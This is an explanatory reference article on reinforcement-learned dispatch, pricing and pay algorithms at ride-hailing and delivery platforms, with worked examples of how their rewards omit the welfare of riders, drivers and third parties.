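# Reinforcement-learned marketplace policies and the welfare of the parties they never optimize for

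## Whose interests a marketplace algorithm's reward counts

Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber, Lyft and the Chinese company DiDi use software to decide what each rider pays, which driver is offered the trip and what that driver is paid. The rule for making these decisions is called the platform's marketplace policy. Engineers can write the policy by hand or use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and learns to favor actions that earn more reward. Most published accounts of reinforcement learning in live use on these platforms concern dispatch, the choice of which driver to offer which trip. The companies keep their fare and pay algorithms largely secret.

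The reward usually tracks something the platform wants, such as profit or completed trips. An excluded party is anyone affected by the policy whose welfare is left out of the reward or counts only insofar as it changes the platform's income. A policy's reward can rise while riders pay more or drivers earn less.

### One trip, divided two ways

Suppose a rider would pay up to £26 for a trip and the platform charges £20. The platform pays the driver £14, but the driver would accept as little as £11, which is the driver's reservation pay. Economists call what each party gains its surplus. The rider's surplus is willingness to pay minus the fare, or £6. The driver's surplus is pay minus reservation pay, or £3. The platform's surplus is the fare minus the driver's pay, or £6 before its other costs.

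Now suppose the platform raises the fare to £24 and cuts the pay to £12. Both people still say yes, and the trip goes ahead.

| | Fare £20, pay £14 | Fare £24, pay £12 |
|---|---|---|
| Rider's surplus | £6 | £2 |
| Driver's surplus | £3 | £1 |
| Platform's surplus | £6 | £12 |
| Total surplus | £15 | £15 |
| Platform's take rate | 30% | 50% |

The usual measures of efficiency miss the change. The same car collects the same rider after the same wait, the trip counts once among completed trips, and total surplus stays at £15, because the total depends only on the gap between £26 and £11. Yet £4 has moved from the rider to the platform and £2 from the driver. The take rate, the share of the fare that the platform keeps, does pick it up, though studies differ on whether they deduct insurance, taxes and promotions first, so take rates from different studies may not be comparable. (Across a whole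 market, the higher fare would also turn some riders away and the lower pay some drivers, which limits how far a platform can profitably go.)

### What the algorithm maximizes

Qin, Zhu and Ye (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for ridesharing*, survey the research on these systems and define the standard terms. The state is the information the algorithm uses to choose an action, such as a driver's location and the time of day. An action is a choice such as offering a trip to a driver, leaving the driver idle or setting a price. After each action, the algorithm receives a reward and the state changes. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and training searches for the policy with the largest total reward over time.

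Rewards that come later usually count for less. At each step into the future, the algorithm multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value function of a policy π is then the discounted reward to expect from a given state onward:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

For example, suppose the reward is the driver's income and a driver has two requests within reach. One pays £14 and ends in a quiet suburb, where the driver can expect to earn £20 over the rest of the shift. The other pays £10 and ends near a station, where the driver can expect to earn £30. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the suburban trip is worth 14 + 0.9 × 20 = £32 and the station trip is worth 10 + 0.9 × 30 = £37, so a reinforcement learning policy sends the driver to the station.

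A bandit, the one-step relative of full reinforcement learning, would pick the suburb. It learns which action brings the most reward now, perhaps taking the situation into account, but ignores how the action changes the next situation. This does no harm when actions don't affect future situations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a test for this in Horizon, Facebook's system for building such policies. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward, the problem is a bandit problem and full reinforcement learning adds nothing. Designers can also combine the two methods. Qin and colleagues report a 2019 pricing design in which a bandit picks the percentage change in the fare, and a learned value function adds the trip's long-run value to the bandit's reward.

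The difference between a plain bandit and full reinforcement learning also matters for excluded parties. A plain bandit can't account for a rider who pays today and deletes the app next week, because it optimizes only immediate reward. Full reinforcement learning can account for that loss if it affects the reward within the algorithm's time horizon.

### Riders, drivers and people with no account

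Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, classify the people a recommendation system affects, and their categories apply easily to transport. Riders are the consumers, drivers are the providers, and the platform is the "system" stakeholder, with its own commercial goals. The system affects upstream stakeholders, such as someone who rents cars to drivers, through a provider, and downstream stakeholders through the consumer's choices. Third parties, such as a resident stuck in traffic or a taxi driver who loses a fare, never deal with the system. Delivery apps add merchants, the restaurants and shops whose trade depends on how the app assigns the couriers who carry their goods.

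*Understanding the impact of ridesharing services on traffic congestion* reports that city officials worry about congestion and pollution, drivers about their working terms, taxi companies about unfair competition, and passengers about sudden jumps in fares. The effects on people who don't use the app are hard to measure but do not look trivial. The US Department of Transportation (2021) summarizes a study of American metropolitan areas in which the arrival of ride-hailing companies was associated with a 0.9% increase in the intensity of congestion, a 4.5% increase in its duration, and an 8.9% fall in public transport ridership. The researchers had no detailed usage data, so they used the years since a company's entry as a proxy, and their results describe the industry's arrival rather than the effect of any particular algorithm.

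### Three ways to be left out

The reward nearly always omits residents and taxi drivers entirely, and it often omits the platform's own riders and drivers too. According to *HCRide* (2025), a dispatch paper that tries to account for riders and drivers, most existing work pursues the operator's revenue, possibly giving both groups a bad experience. Profit is the typical reward in the pricing studies that Qin and colleagues tabulate. In one simulation, built on DiDi data from Hangzhou, the algorithm sets both the fare and the driver's wage per kilometre. Its reward is revenue minus wages, so drivers' pay counts as a cost.

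*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect harm to interests that the reward omits. It models a world with several attributes that people care about and a resource limit, so that more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. The reward depends on only some of the attributes, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The paper proves that if optimization settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the algorithm could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute that the reward includes, and score higher, so that point would not be the optimum.

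In the single trip, the floors are the points at which the rider and the driver refuse. An algorithm that maximized the platform's surplus, given both limits, would charge £26, pay £11 and keep the whole £15 for the platform. A real platform does not know those limits exactly, and competitors may undercut it. The theorem also requires a trade-off between the parties' interests. A shorter drive to the pickup point helps the rider, the driver and the platform, so a narrow reward does no harm there. The theorem does apply to fares and pay, because money that goes to one party cannot also go to another.

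Other parties' interests enter the reward only through a proxy. In *RideGym* (2026), a simulation interface for shared rides, for example, the reward rises with trip distance and the number of passengers, which together stand for platform revenue. It falls with passengers' expected travel time and with the detours that new pickups impose on people already in the car. The formula has no term for a driver's pay, fuel or hours. *RideGym* includes passenger satisfaction because it "may influence future platform retention". Qin and colleagues give the same rationale for dispatch in general, arguing that riders with persistently bad experiences eventually leave, which then hurts the company's finances.

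Such proxies protect people only up to a point. Acceptance is a yes or a no, and the rider in the example accepts at both £20 and £24, so a reward that counts acceptances stays the same while the rider loses £4. Retention responds to more than acceptance does, but slowly. Qin and colleagues describe the long delay before changes in people's habits and feelings affect the reward as an open difficulty for learning. Discounting also reduces the weight of later losses. Rawat reports that the shopping site Tmall used a factor of 0.99 per day in its pricing experiments; at that rate, £1 of income lost six months from now counts as about 16p. Rawat also reports that the value function in DiDi's dispatch system stops at the end of the driver's working day, so it leaves out the possibility that a driver gives up on the platform next month. People with few alternatives stay however badly they do, so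 a proxy of this kind measures how easily someone can leave rather than how well they are doing.

Finally, a reward may include a group's interests only as a total. According to Qin and colleagues, research on matching typically aims at total driver income together with service quality, and the system's reward is the sum of the individual drivers' rewards. This sum does not measure how income is divided among drivers. If one policy earns two drivers £100 each and another earns them £170 and £40, the second scores higher because its total is £10 greater.

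Sums across groups hide even more. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a simulation in which language models play the drivers, keeps a separate account for each party. A driver's income is a share of the fares, plus compensation for moving to where the platform wants cars, minus the cost of driving and time. The platform's profit is its commission minus that same compensation. When the two accounts are added, the compensation cancels out, whatever its size.

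### A problem of specification

All of this can happen even when the learning works correctly. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), another ride-hailing paper, notes that a policy penalized too heavily for pickup delay may reject distant passengers or hold their requests indefinitely. A passenger whom no car sets out to collect adds nothing to pickup delay. The error is in the specification, the step at which people write down what the algorithm should maximize.

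Horizon makes that step unusually visible because it stores a list of business metrics for each decision, rather than a reward. It computes the reward only at training time, when a user picks a weight for each metric and the system adds up the weighted values. If nobody recorded how drivers fared, no choice of weights can make the reward include their welfare. Burke and colleagues note that the standard datasets for recommendation research contain little or nothing about anyone but the consumer.

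Including a party's interests in the reward does not guarantee their protection either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a hypothetical restaurant agent trained on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. The agent has a fixed budget and must choose between many cheap meals and fewer good ones. Someone has to decide how to weight the two goals, and under some weightings the agent's best plan sacrifices satisfaction completely.

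Whether a narrow reward counts as a mistake depends on whose goals it was supposed to express. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer leaves out things that the designer values and is worse off as a result. A company that wants profit and trains on profit has not made that mistake, and other people bear the loss. The company has a commercial reason to fix a reward that drives customers away, but not to fix one that takes £6 from a rider and a driver who both keep using the platform.

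### Revenue, profit and trip volume

The exact quantity a platform maximizes, often loosely called "revenue", determines who is at risk. If the reward is total fares, the platform gains by charging riders more, until too many leave. It gains nothing by paying drivers less, because pay is not in the sum. If the reward is profit, here fares minus pay, the platform gains as much by paying a driver a pound less as by charging a rider a pound more. Revenue and profit can diverge sharply in practice. According to Rawat, in one of Tmall's experiments, staff who priced luxury goods by hand during a clearance season kept revenue coming in but cut prices below cost, so profit per visitor turned negative. The low prices presumably benefited shoppers.

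The effect of a higher fare also depends on whether the driver's pay rises with it. *Duopolistic platform competition for revenue and throughput* (2020) defines a platform's revenue as a fixed share of the price times the number of matches, and the worker receives the rest of the price. Under a fixed split, a higher fare raises the driver's pay on every trip that still happens. If the driver in the example had kept 70% of the £24 fare, pay would have risen to £16.80, and only the rider would have borne the increase. Qin and colleagues note that most of the research assumes pay is roughly proportional to the fare. When a platform sets pay separately, as in the Hangzhou simulation, the algorithm can also learn to cut pay.

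Rewarding a policy for trip volume, or throughput, can reduce drivers' earnings and add traffic, even though the policy gains nothing from a higher fare. Chaudhari, Byers and Terzi (2020), in *Learn to Earn*, tested the effect on drivers in a simulation built on New York taxi records from September 2015, mostly with 5,000 drivers and a day with over 232,000 ride requests. They trained one policy to maximize drivers' earnings net of costs and another to maximize completed rides, with a reward of +1 for each successful pickup and −1 for each fruitless wait. Fares came from the same historical records in both cases, and the policies differed only in their advice to drivers about where to wait or go. Under the policy trained on completed rides, drivers could earn over $1 less per ride. The researchers suggest that the additional rides may take drivers to poor locations and so reduce their later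 earnings. When they added more drivers than demand required, the two policies served nearly the same share of requests, but drivers under the policy trained on completed rides still earned less per ride, by a statistically significant margin.

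## How learned dispatch assigns trips to drivers

To train their dispatch systems, DiDi uses the fare as the reward and Lyft uses the driver's dollar earnings, while Uber describes its reward only in part. None of the three simply maximizes platform revenue. The systems therefore look more like the policy that Chaudhari and colleagues trained on drivers' earnings than the one they trained on completed rides, although Chaudhari and colleagues subtracted drivers' costs and the companies' published formulas do not. In a live test, DiDi's system raised the value of completed trips by about 1.3%, which the company reports as driver income. Uber reports a gain of about 0.5% in driver earnings. The tests could not determine whether drivers ended up better off.

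### Matching in batches

The simplest way to dispatch is to send each rider the nearest free driver. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, use two riders to show how this rule goes wrong at Lyft. Rider 1 is two minutes from driver B and three from driver A, so B goes to Rider 1. Moments later Rider 2 appears, five minutes from B and ten from A, but only A is free. The two pickups take 12 minutes in total. They would have taken 8 if A had gone to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2. When free drivers are scarce, long pickups keep drivers away from other riders, which makes the next pickup even longer.

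Every few seconds, Lyft therefore gathers all open requests and free drivers into a batch and matches them together. Each possible pairing of rider *i* with driver *j* has a weight *w*, a number for how good the match would be. The algorithm picks the set of pairings with the largest total weight:

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,a_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for each driver } j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for each rider } i$$

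Here *a* is 1 if the algorithm makes the match and 0 if it doesn't, and the constraints prevent anyone from getting two matches. Standard methods solve this problem quickly, and DiDi solves one every two seconds. The platform can pursue its goals for dispatch only by setting the weights or limiting which pairings are allowed. Weights based only on pickup distance don't account for where drivers will be when their trips end, so reinforcement learning is used to supply weights that do.

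### Each driver as an agent

DiDi, Lyft and Uber each learn a value function for a single driver and use it for all drivers, because treating the whole fleet as one decision-maker would create an unmanageable number of possible assignments. At Lyft and Uber, the driver's state is a place and a time. DiDi's 2022 system stores only places and updates constantly to reflect the time of day. The driver either serves a trip, which ends at a new place, or stays idle.

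Azagirre and colleagues illustrate such a value with two drivers who log on in Oakland at 7 am. One earns $300 before logging off, and the other, who takes fewer trips or stops early, earns $150. The value of Oakland at 7 am is the average of the two, $225.

The algorithm learns values from completed trips and idle intervals, moving each estimate a little toward what the latest one implies. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, give the basic update for DiDi:

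$$V(s) := V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

The driver starts at *s* and ends at *s′*, *r* is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the learning rate α sets how far each new observation moves the estimate. The bracketed term is the difference between the value of the trip, including the driver's prospects at its destination, and the existing estimate for the starting place.

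Suppose a driver is in a place worth £20, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. One request pays £12 and ends somewhere worth £15. Another pays £15 and ends somewhere worth £8. The bracket gives each trip a score:

- £12 trip: 12 + 0.9 × 15 − 20 = 5.5
- £15 trip: 15 + 0.9 × 8 − 20 = 2.2

The cheaper trip scores higher because it leaves the driver in a better place. If the driver takes it, the value of the starting place rises by a tenth of the score, from £20 to £20.55. If the driver instead stays put without a trip, the reward is zero, the score is 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, and the value falls to £19.80. Places where drivers often sit idle therefore lose value, even though the formula has no explicit penalty for waiting.

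If the algorithm uses the same score as the matching weight, subtracting V(s) affects which driver gets a trip. Suppose a second driver is just as close to the £12 request but is in a place worth only £14. The trip scores 11.5 for that driver and 5.5 for the first, so the algorithm sends the second driver and keeps the better-placed one for a later request.

In practice, the scores also depend on time and the risk of cancellation. Lyft discounts the value of the destination according to the length of the trip. DiDi multiplies the whole score by the estimated probability that the trip will go ahead. If that probability were 30% for the £12 trip and 90% for the £15 trip, the scores would become 1.65 and 1.98, and the system would choose the £15 trip.

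### What each company rewards

| | Reward for a trip | Reward for idling | How the system stores and updates values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi (2022) | Fare, averaged over recent trips from the same area | Zero | A table of places, updated every 10 seconds |
| Lyft (2021) | Driver's dollar earnings, elsewhere called the trip fare | Zero | A weighted mix of factors such as place, time and vehicle type, updated live |
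| Uber (2025) | A trip reward that Uber does not define | Zero | A neural network, retrained weekly |

DiDi averages fares so that short-lived surcharges and promotions don't distort what the algorithm learns. A trip's own fare counts only through its effect on the average.

The fare a rider pays can differ from what the driver receives. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues report results for "total driver income", but they define it as proportional to the total price of completed trips. That figure tracks drivers' pay only if drivers get a fixed share of the fare. Azagirre and colleagues use "earnings" and "fare" for the same term in the formula for Lyft's reward, so it is unclear which of the two the reward measures.

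Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* (2025) is less specific about the reward. The driver collects it at pickup, but Uber doesn't say whether it is the fare, the driver's pay or something else. For the matching system as a whole, Uber mentions rewards "in the shape of utilization and throughput", roughly how busy drivers are and how many trips they complete.

### Where company priorities enter

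The learned value is only one part of the weight that DiDi gives to a match. The full formula is:

$$E = p\,\big[\,w_{\text{rew}}\,r^{*} + w_{\text{res}}\,(\gamma V(s') - V(s))^{*} - w_{p}\,f^{*}\,\big]$$

The asterisks mark quantities that the system has rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *p* is the probability that the trip goes ahead. The last term, *f*, is a penalty that the company can define as it likes. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest basing it on pickup distance or waiting time, and say such penalties serve "some business purposes".

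The three *w* terms are the weights on the fare, the driver's future prospects and the pickup-distance penalty. DiDi's engineers search in a simulator for the combination that does best on an objective they choose, such as total driver income. In City I, the penalty's weight rose from only 0.002 at the start of the day to 0.004 at the end. In City II, where riders canceled more often, it rose from 0.22 to 0.55. Riders and drivers both benefit from short pickups, but the penalty had a substantial weight only where DiDi was losing trips because of long pickups.

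Engineers can also change the reward itself. In *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a DiDi system with two alternative rewards. One is the total price of the orders served, which they call driver income. The other is negative pickup distance, which stands for the rider's experience. They used the distance reward for quiet periods, when orders and drivers were nearly in balance, and the price reward for peaks. In DiDi's simulator, the price version raised total driver income by 0.7% to 3.9% over the best competing method.

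### What the reward leaves out

None of the published formulas subtracts fuel, wear or the other costs of running a car. Suppose two trips pay £15 each and end in equally good places, but one requires extra driving that costs the driver £2 in fuel and wear. That trip's score falls only to the extent that the extra driving takes more time, makes a cancellation more likely or triggers a distance penalty.

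The formulas also leave out the value of a driver's unpaid time. For a driver who values an hour at £10, waiting an hour for a £5 fare is a loss. In the reward, it is a gain of £5, slightly discounted for the delay. A heavier discount would make waiting look worse, but companies don't base the discount factor on the value of drivers' time. Uber calls it "a numerical trick" that keeps values finite. Measuring drivers' actual standby time requires other evidence, such as the UK trip records discussed later.

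The score doesn't depend on how earnings are spread among drivers either. If two drivers on the same corner are equally suited to the £12 and £15 trips in the example, the total score is 7.7 whichever driver gets which, even if one has earned £150 that day and the other £30. Fairness-aware systems, covered in a later section, take that difference into account.

Some riders may also lose out. The rider in the example who pays £15 ranks below the one who pays £12 because of where the trip ends. Both get a car when there are plenty of drivers, but in a shortage the rider going to the less valuable area is more likely to wait. That wait lowers the reward only if it leads to a lost trip or the company has added a waiting penalty.

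### Testing a whole market at once

Dispatch teams test new algorithms with switchback experiments, which alternate a whole market between two algorithms and compare results across the blocks of time. The usual software test, which gives the new version to a random half of users, works poorly for dispatch. If Lyft used a new algorithm for half of its riders and drivers, any improvement in where cars ended up would also help the other half, which would bias the comparison.

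Azagirre and colleagues describe the design of Lyft's experiment, using one-hour blocks as a simplified example. In each region, one algorithm, chosen at random, runs for the first hour and the other runs for the second. Lyft reverses the order the following week, so each hour of the week is tested once under each algorithm. The researchers discard the data around each switch. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after the new algorithm came on, because it could move drivers toward busy areas only when riders were going there. To see the full effect, Lyft needed blocks of more than four hours, which meant fewer blocks per week and a longer experiment.

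DiDi's test lasted two weeks in five cities and switched every three hours between the new algorithm and its standard short-sighted one. Total driver income, in DiDi's sense of trip value, rose by 1.342% on average:

| City | Size | Requests in the test | Driver income | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Large | 4.46 million | +1.977% | +0.260% |
| II | Large | 6.08 million | +1.255% | +0.680% |
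| IV | Medium | 1.04 million | +0.279% | +0.453% |
| V | Small | 0.47 million | −0.739% | −0.822% |
| VI | Small | 0.19 million | +0.145% | −1.102% |

The average weights cities by their number of requests, so Cities I and II make up 86% of it. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that looking ahead helps less in small cities because riders and drivers are more spread out. They publish no margins of error, so the small-city results could be noise. In City VI, income rose slightly while the completion rate fell by more than 1%, which is worse for riders if the result is real. The researchers also had to test a limited version of the algorithm, with special rules for cases such as new drivers and orders that had waited a very long time.

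Lyft ran its switchback experiments for about a month in 2021, across all the regions it served. The share of requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated from internal models that the change would add over $30 million a year in revenue, and adopted the algorithm everywhere. Azagirre and colleagues write that drivers got more opportunities to earn and riders got lower prices, but their table of results has no figure for either.

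*At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (Kellogg Insight, 2023), based on an interview with Sébastien Martin, one of the Lyft researchers, mentions a "corresponding increase in drivers' earnings" but again gives no number. Martin explains that the gain came from keeping drivers busier, since the number of people using Lyft did not grow. Busier drivers also spend more on fuel, so the rise in earnings would overstate their gain even if its size were known.

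Uber uses the system in over 400 cities. It reports that driver earnings rose 0.52% and rider cancellations fell 2.2% in switchback experiments around the world. For a driver who makes £600 a week, a 0.52% increase is about £3. The company gives no margins of error and doesn't say how long the tests ran or whether it measured earnings per driver, per hour or in total.

### What switchbacks cannot detect

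A switchback test can measure effects that appear within a few hours, such as changes in cancellations or pickup times, but not how many drivers join or leave because of the new algorithm. Drivers in the test work under both algorithms, often on the same day. If the new algorithm attracts more drivers, they work in both sets of time blocks, so comparing the blocks doesn't show the increase.

This could wipe out the gain for individual drivers. Suppose 1,000 drivers earn an average of £100 a day and better dispatch raises their total earnings by 0.52%, to £100,520. If five more people start driving and total earnings stay at that level, the average falls back to almost exactly £100. The platform would still record higher total earnings for drivers. Drivers could also leave if the algorithm made their work worse in ways the reward doesn't measure.

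The test also can't show the effect of later changes to prices and pay, because both algorithms normally run under the same fare and pay rules. After the launch, a platform that sets pay separately could cut its rates by about 0.5%, returning drivers to their previous earnings and keeping the gain for itself. Azagirre and colleagues note that savings from better matching can reach users "through lower prices or higher earnings", but the matching algorithm doesn't determine which, or whether the savings reach users at all.

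Short blocks can also understate the benefit. After each switch, the new algorithm starts with drivers where the old one sent them. DiDi switched every three hours, about as long as Lyft's measures took to settle. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind usually underestimate long-term effects.

One way around these problems is to compare whole cities over a longer period. DiDi launched its algorithm fully in one city in late December 2021, and the researchers compared that city's performance with a forecast based on its own history and data from 36 other cities. They found an improvement of about 5.3%, much more than in the switchback, but caution that seasonal changes may explain part of the difference. They combined several metrics, which they did not name for business reasons, so we can't tell definitively from the result how drivers' income changed. They also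 measured performance soon after the launch, probably too early to capture much change in the number of drivers or their pay.

### The systems of 2026

In simulations of three cities, *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the completion rate of DiDi's 2022 algorithm was about 0.5% to 0.7% below that of the company's current production system. The paper's replacement is a generative model that uses no reinforcement learning. It is trained on pairs that led to completed trips, and it builds the set of matches one pair at a time. Its inputs include platform revenue, pickup time and an estimate of future value.

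In a 14-day live test in three cities, with one-hour blocks, GenMatch raised driver income by 2.99% and the total value of trips by 2.97%. The two would rise together if drivers received a fixed share of fares, or if "driver income" were again another name for trip value. Completed trips rose by 3.84%, so if the income figure is a total, drivers earned about 0.8% less per trip and their extra income came from doing more trips.

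DiDi also uses a learned policy to decide when to hold back a possible match in case a better one turns up. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes a bandit for this task. In its basic reward, the bandit gains 1 for a completed trip and loses more when the rider cancels than when the driver does. Liu, Wan and Lu explain that riders' bad experiences are harder to predict from past data, and that business impact also influenced the weights. In a 21-day test in five Brazilian cities, driver income rose by 0.50% and rider cancellations fell by about 2%. The 0.92% fall in driver cancellations was not statistically significant.

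The researchers also tried giving more weight to driver cancellations. Driver cancellations then fell slightly more, by 1.06%, but driver income rose by only 0.43%, and the drop in rider cancellations after a driver had accepted shrank from 1.99% to 1.20%. The differences are small, but they suggest that penalizing driver cancellations more heavily does not reliably raise drivers' income.

DiDi then replaced the handmade reward with a learned one. In *ALIGN-HOLD*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of similar decisions, only one of which led to a completed trip. The model learns to score the successful decision higher, and its scores become the reward. In a 28-day test in May and June 2026, again in five Brazilian cities, the learned reward raised driver income by 0.64% and trip completion by 0.57% compared with EXHOLD. The system now serves DiDi's Brazilian market.

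A reward learned this way still treats completion as the sign of a good match, so a badly paid trip counts as much as a well-paid one if the driver completes it. In one live comparison, when Zhang and colleagues left out a step that filters ambiguous data, completion still rose by 0.17%, but driver income fell by 0.37%.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a learned dispatch system for food delivery at DoorDash. The system adjusts a single weight, which sets how strongly the matching algorithm favors fast delivery over giving one courier several orders at once. The reward falls as deliveries take longer and as couriers spend more time beyond a direct trip, but it contains no term for courier pay.

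DoorDash tested the system for two weeks in about 4,000 regions, which it reassigned at random every two hours. The share of orders delivered in batches rose by about half a percentage point. The time couriers spent on each delivery fell by 1.3 seconds, from more than 19 minutes, and delivery times did not change significantly. Whether couriers benefit depends on how DoorDash pays them for batched orders, which the test did not measure.

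The same values can also direct driverless cars. *Value Function is All You Need* (2021), from DiDi, combined dispatch with repositioning, which means moving idle vehicles to places where riders are likely to appear. Uber now uses its value function to match and reposition driverless cars on its platform. It is also securing a supply of these cars through a $300 million investment in the carmaker Lucid, tied to at least 20,000 autonomous vehicles (S&P Global, 2026).

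Uber trained its value function on the trips and idle time of drivers on its platform. That function can now help driverless cars reach the places where those drivers earn the most. When a driverless car takes a trip that a human driver would have served, the money goes to the car's owner and the platform. The driver's lost income affects the value function only indirectly, if idle time in the area increases and lowers the estimated value of that place. Even then, the reward would not subtract the driver's loss.

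## How a learning platform sets fares and driver pay

The fare and the driver's pay determine who receives the gain from better matching. In its first years, Uber took a fixed percentage of each fare, so a higher fare also raised the driver's pay. The company now calculates the two separately, which would let an income-maximizing algorithm change one without changing the other.

### From a commission to two prices

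Uber's *Rider price and driver fare* dates the fixed-percentage split of fares to 2010, when the company offered only premium cars. Upfront pricing later loosened the link between fares and driver pay. By 2016, riders in some markets agreed to a fare that Uber had calculated from a predicted route, while drivers earned a set rate per mile and minute. A spokesman told Fortune (2016) that the two amounts might "differ slightly from time to time" because no prediction is perfect. Uber said it underestimated the route more often than it overestimated it, and paid the difference itself when it did.

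In 2017, Uber made the gap between fares and driver pay deliberate when it started to vary fares by route and time of day in 14 markets (Fortune, 2017). It used past rides to estimate how much customers were willing to pay, but did not change drivers' rates. Some riders paid more than the standard fare, while others paid less, particularly on shared trips, according to Fortune. Uber told drivers in a notice that its fee now "equals what the rider pays minus what you earn".

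In many places, drivers could still calculate their pay from a trip's mileage and time until 2022. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* describes how Uber replaced the mileage and time rates in 24 US cities with a single offer for each trip. Drivers could now see the pay and destination before accepting, as they had asked, but they no longer had the formula behind the pay. Uber lists demand at the destination among the new inputs. A driver would accept less for a trip that ends where the next fare is easy to find, so this input also carries information about reservation pay, the least a driver will accept.

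There is a good case for dropping the fixed percentage. Suppose a rider will pay at most £20 to reach a remote suburb, and no driver will go there for less than £18. Under a 25% commission, the driver would get at most £15, so the trip would not happen. If the platform instead charges £19.50 and pays the driver £18.50, the trip happens and the rider, driver and platform all gain. In Selcuk and Gokpinar's spatial model of ride-hailing, flexible commissions spread drivers across locations more efficiently than fixed ones and keep more drivers on the platform. In *How can pricing serve riders and drivers?*, Uber also argues that a flexible fee helps it offer riders affordable trips and drivers dependable earnings. But a flexible commission also lets the platform take much more on other trips, for example £12 rather than £1.

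### One market under three pricing rules

In an example market, riders request 100 − 2*p* trips in one hour at a fare of *p* pounds, and drivers will serve 4*w* − 20 trips at pay of *w* pounds per trip. The keenest rider would pay almost £50, and the cheapest driver would work for a little over £5.

If the platform takes no commission, the fare *p* equals driver pay, and requests match supply when 100 − 2*p* = 4*p* − 20, which gives a fare of £20 and 60 trips. Under a 25% commission, drivers receive 0.75*p*, so the market clears at a fare of £24.

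When the platform controls both numbers, it can start from the number of trips, *Q*. The highest fare at which riders request *Q* trips is 50 − *Q*/2, and the lowest pay at which drivers serve them is 5 + *Q*/4. The platform's income is the gap between the two, multiplied by the number of trips:

$$(p - w)\,Q = (45 - 0.75\,Q)\,Q$$

This peaks at 30 trips, with a fare of £35 and pay of £12.50.

| | No platform margin | 25% commission | Fare and pay both free |
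|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | £20 | £24 | £35 |
| Driver's pay | £20 | £18 | £12.50 |
| Trips per hour | 60 | 52 | 30 |
| Platform income | £0 | £312 | £675 |
| Rider surplus | £900 | £676 | £225 |
| Driver surplus | £450 | £338 | £112.50 |
| Total surplus | £1,350 | £1,326 | £1,012.50 |

Rider and driver surplus are each the area of a triangle. With no margin, for example, the gains of the 60 riders fall from £30 for the rider willing to pay the most to zero for the last, so rider surplus is 30 × 60 / 2 = £900.

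The last column results from monopoly power, which is power over buyers, and monopsony power, which is power over workers. Compared with the £20 price, riders pay £15 more on each of the 30 remaining trips, which gives the platform £450. Drivers receive £7.50 less on each, which gives it another £225. The other 30 trips no longer happen, so riders and drivers lose the £337.50 they would have gained from them. In the single-trip example at the start of this reference, a wider margin only moved money between the parties, but across a whole market it also reduces the total gain.

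How far each force goes depends on how strongly people respond. Let ε_r be the percentage fall in requests when the fare rises by 1%, and ε_d the percentage rise in the trips drivers will serve when pay rises by 1%. An income-maximizing platform settles where

$$p\left(1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_r}\right) = w\left(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon_d}\right)$$

The left side is the income the platform gains from one more trip, minus what it loses by lowering everyone's fare slightly to attract that trip. The right side is the cost of the trip, including the extra the platform spends by raising every driver's pay slightly to get it served. Both sides equal £20 in the example. If riders respond less to fares, or drivers respond less to pay, the platform can set a wider gap between the two.

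### What the second lever is worth

With the commission fixed at 25%, controlling the fare earns the platform almost nothing extra in this example. The best fare, £25, brings in £312.50, only 50p more than the market-clearing fare. But the platform could reach the £675 without setting pay separately if it announced a commission of about 64%.

Setting fares and pay separately becomes valuable when conditions differ between trips. Suppose the platform also runs a late-night market with the same demand, but where every driver needs £15 more per trip. The best fare there is £40 and the best pay is £25, so the platform keeps 37.5%. The best single commission for both markets, about 47%, earns the platform £831 an hour in total, compared with £975 when it sets fares and pay freely in each market.

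*Price, Wage and Fixed Commission in On-Demand Matching* (Hu and Zhou, 2017) proves that, under a mild condition, the best flat commission earns at least 75% of the profit available when the platform sets prices and wages freely. That freedom therefore adds at most a third to the profit from the best flat commission. *The Role of Surge Pricing on a Service Platform with Self-Scheduling Capacity* (Cachon, Daniels and Lobel, 2015) likewise finds that a fixed commission generally earns close to the maximum profit when fares move with demand. Most of the jump from £312 to £675 comes from abandoning the 25% commission, though setting fares and pay separately probably makes that easier. Drivers would notice a commission that rose from 25% to 35%, but a rise is harder to spot when the fee varies from trip to trip and there is no headline rate.

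Actual take rates are well below 64%. Uber puts its average US service fee at around 20%, excluding insurance, taxes and other third-party fees. *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy* (Fisher, 2025) uses public figures for around 2017 that imply a commission of over a third. The worked example has only one platform. Competitors would make riders and drivers more responsive to fares and pay, which would narrow the margin.

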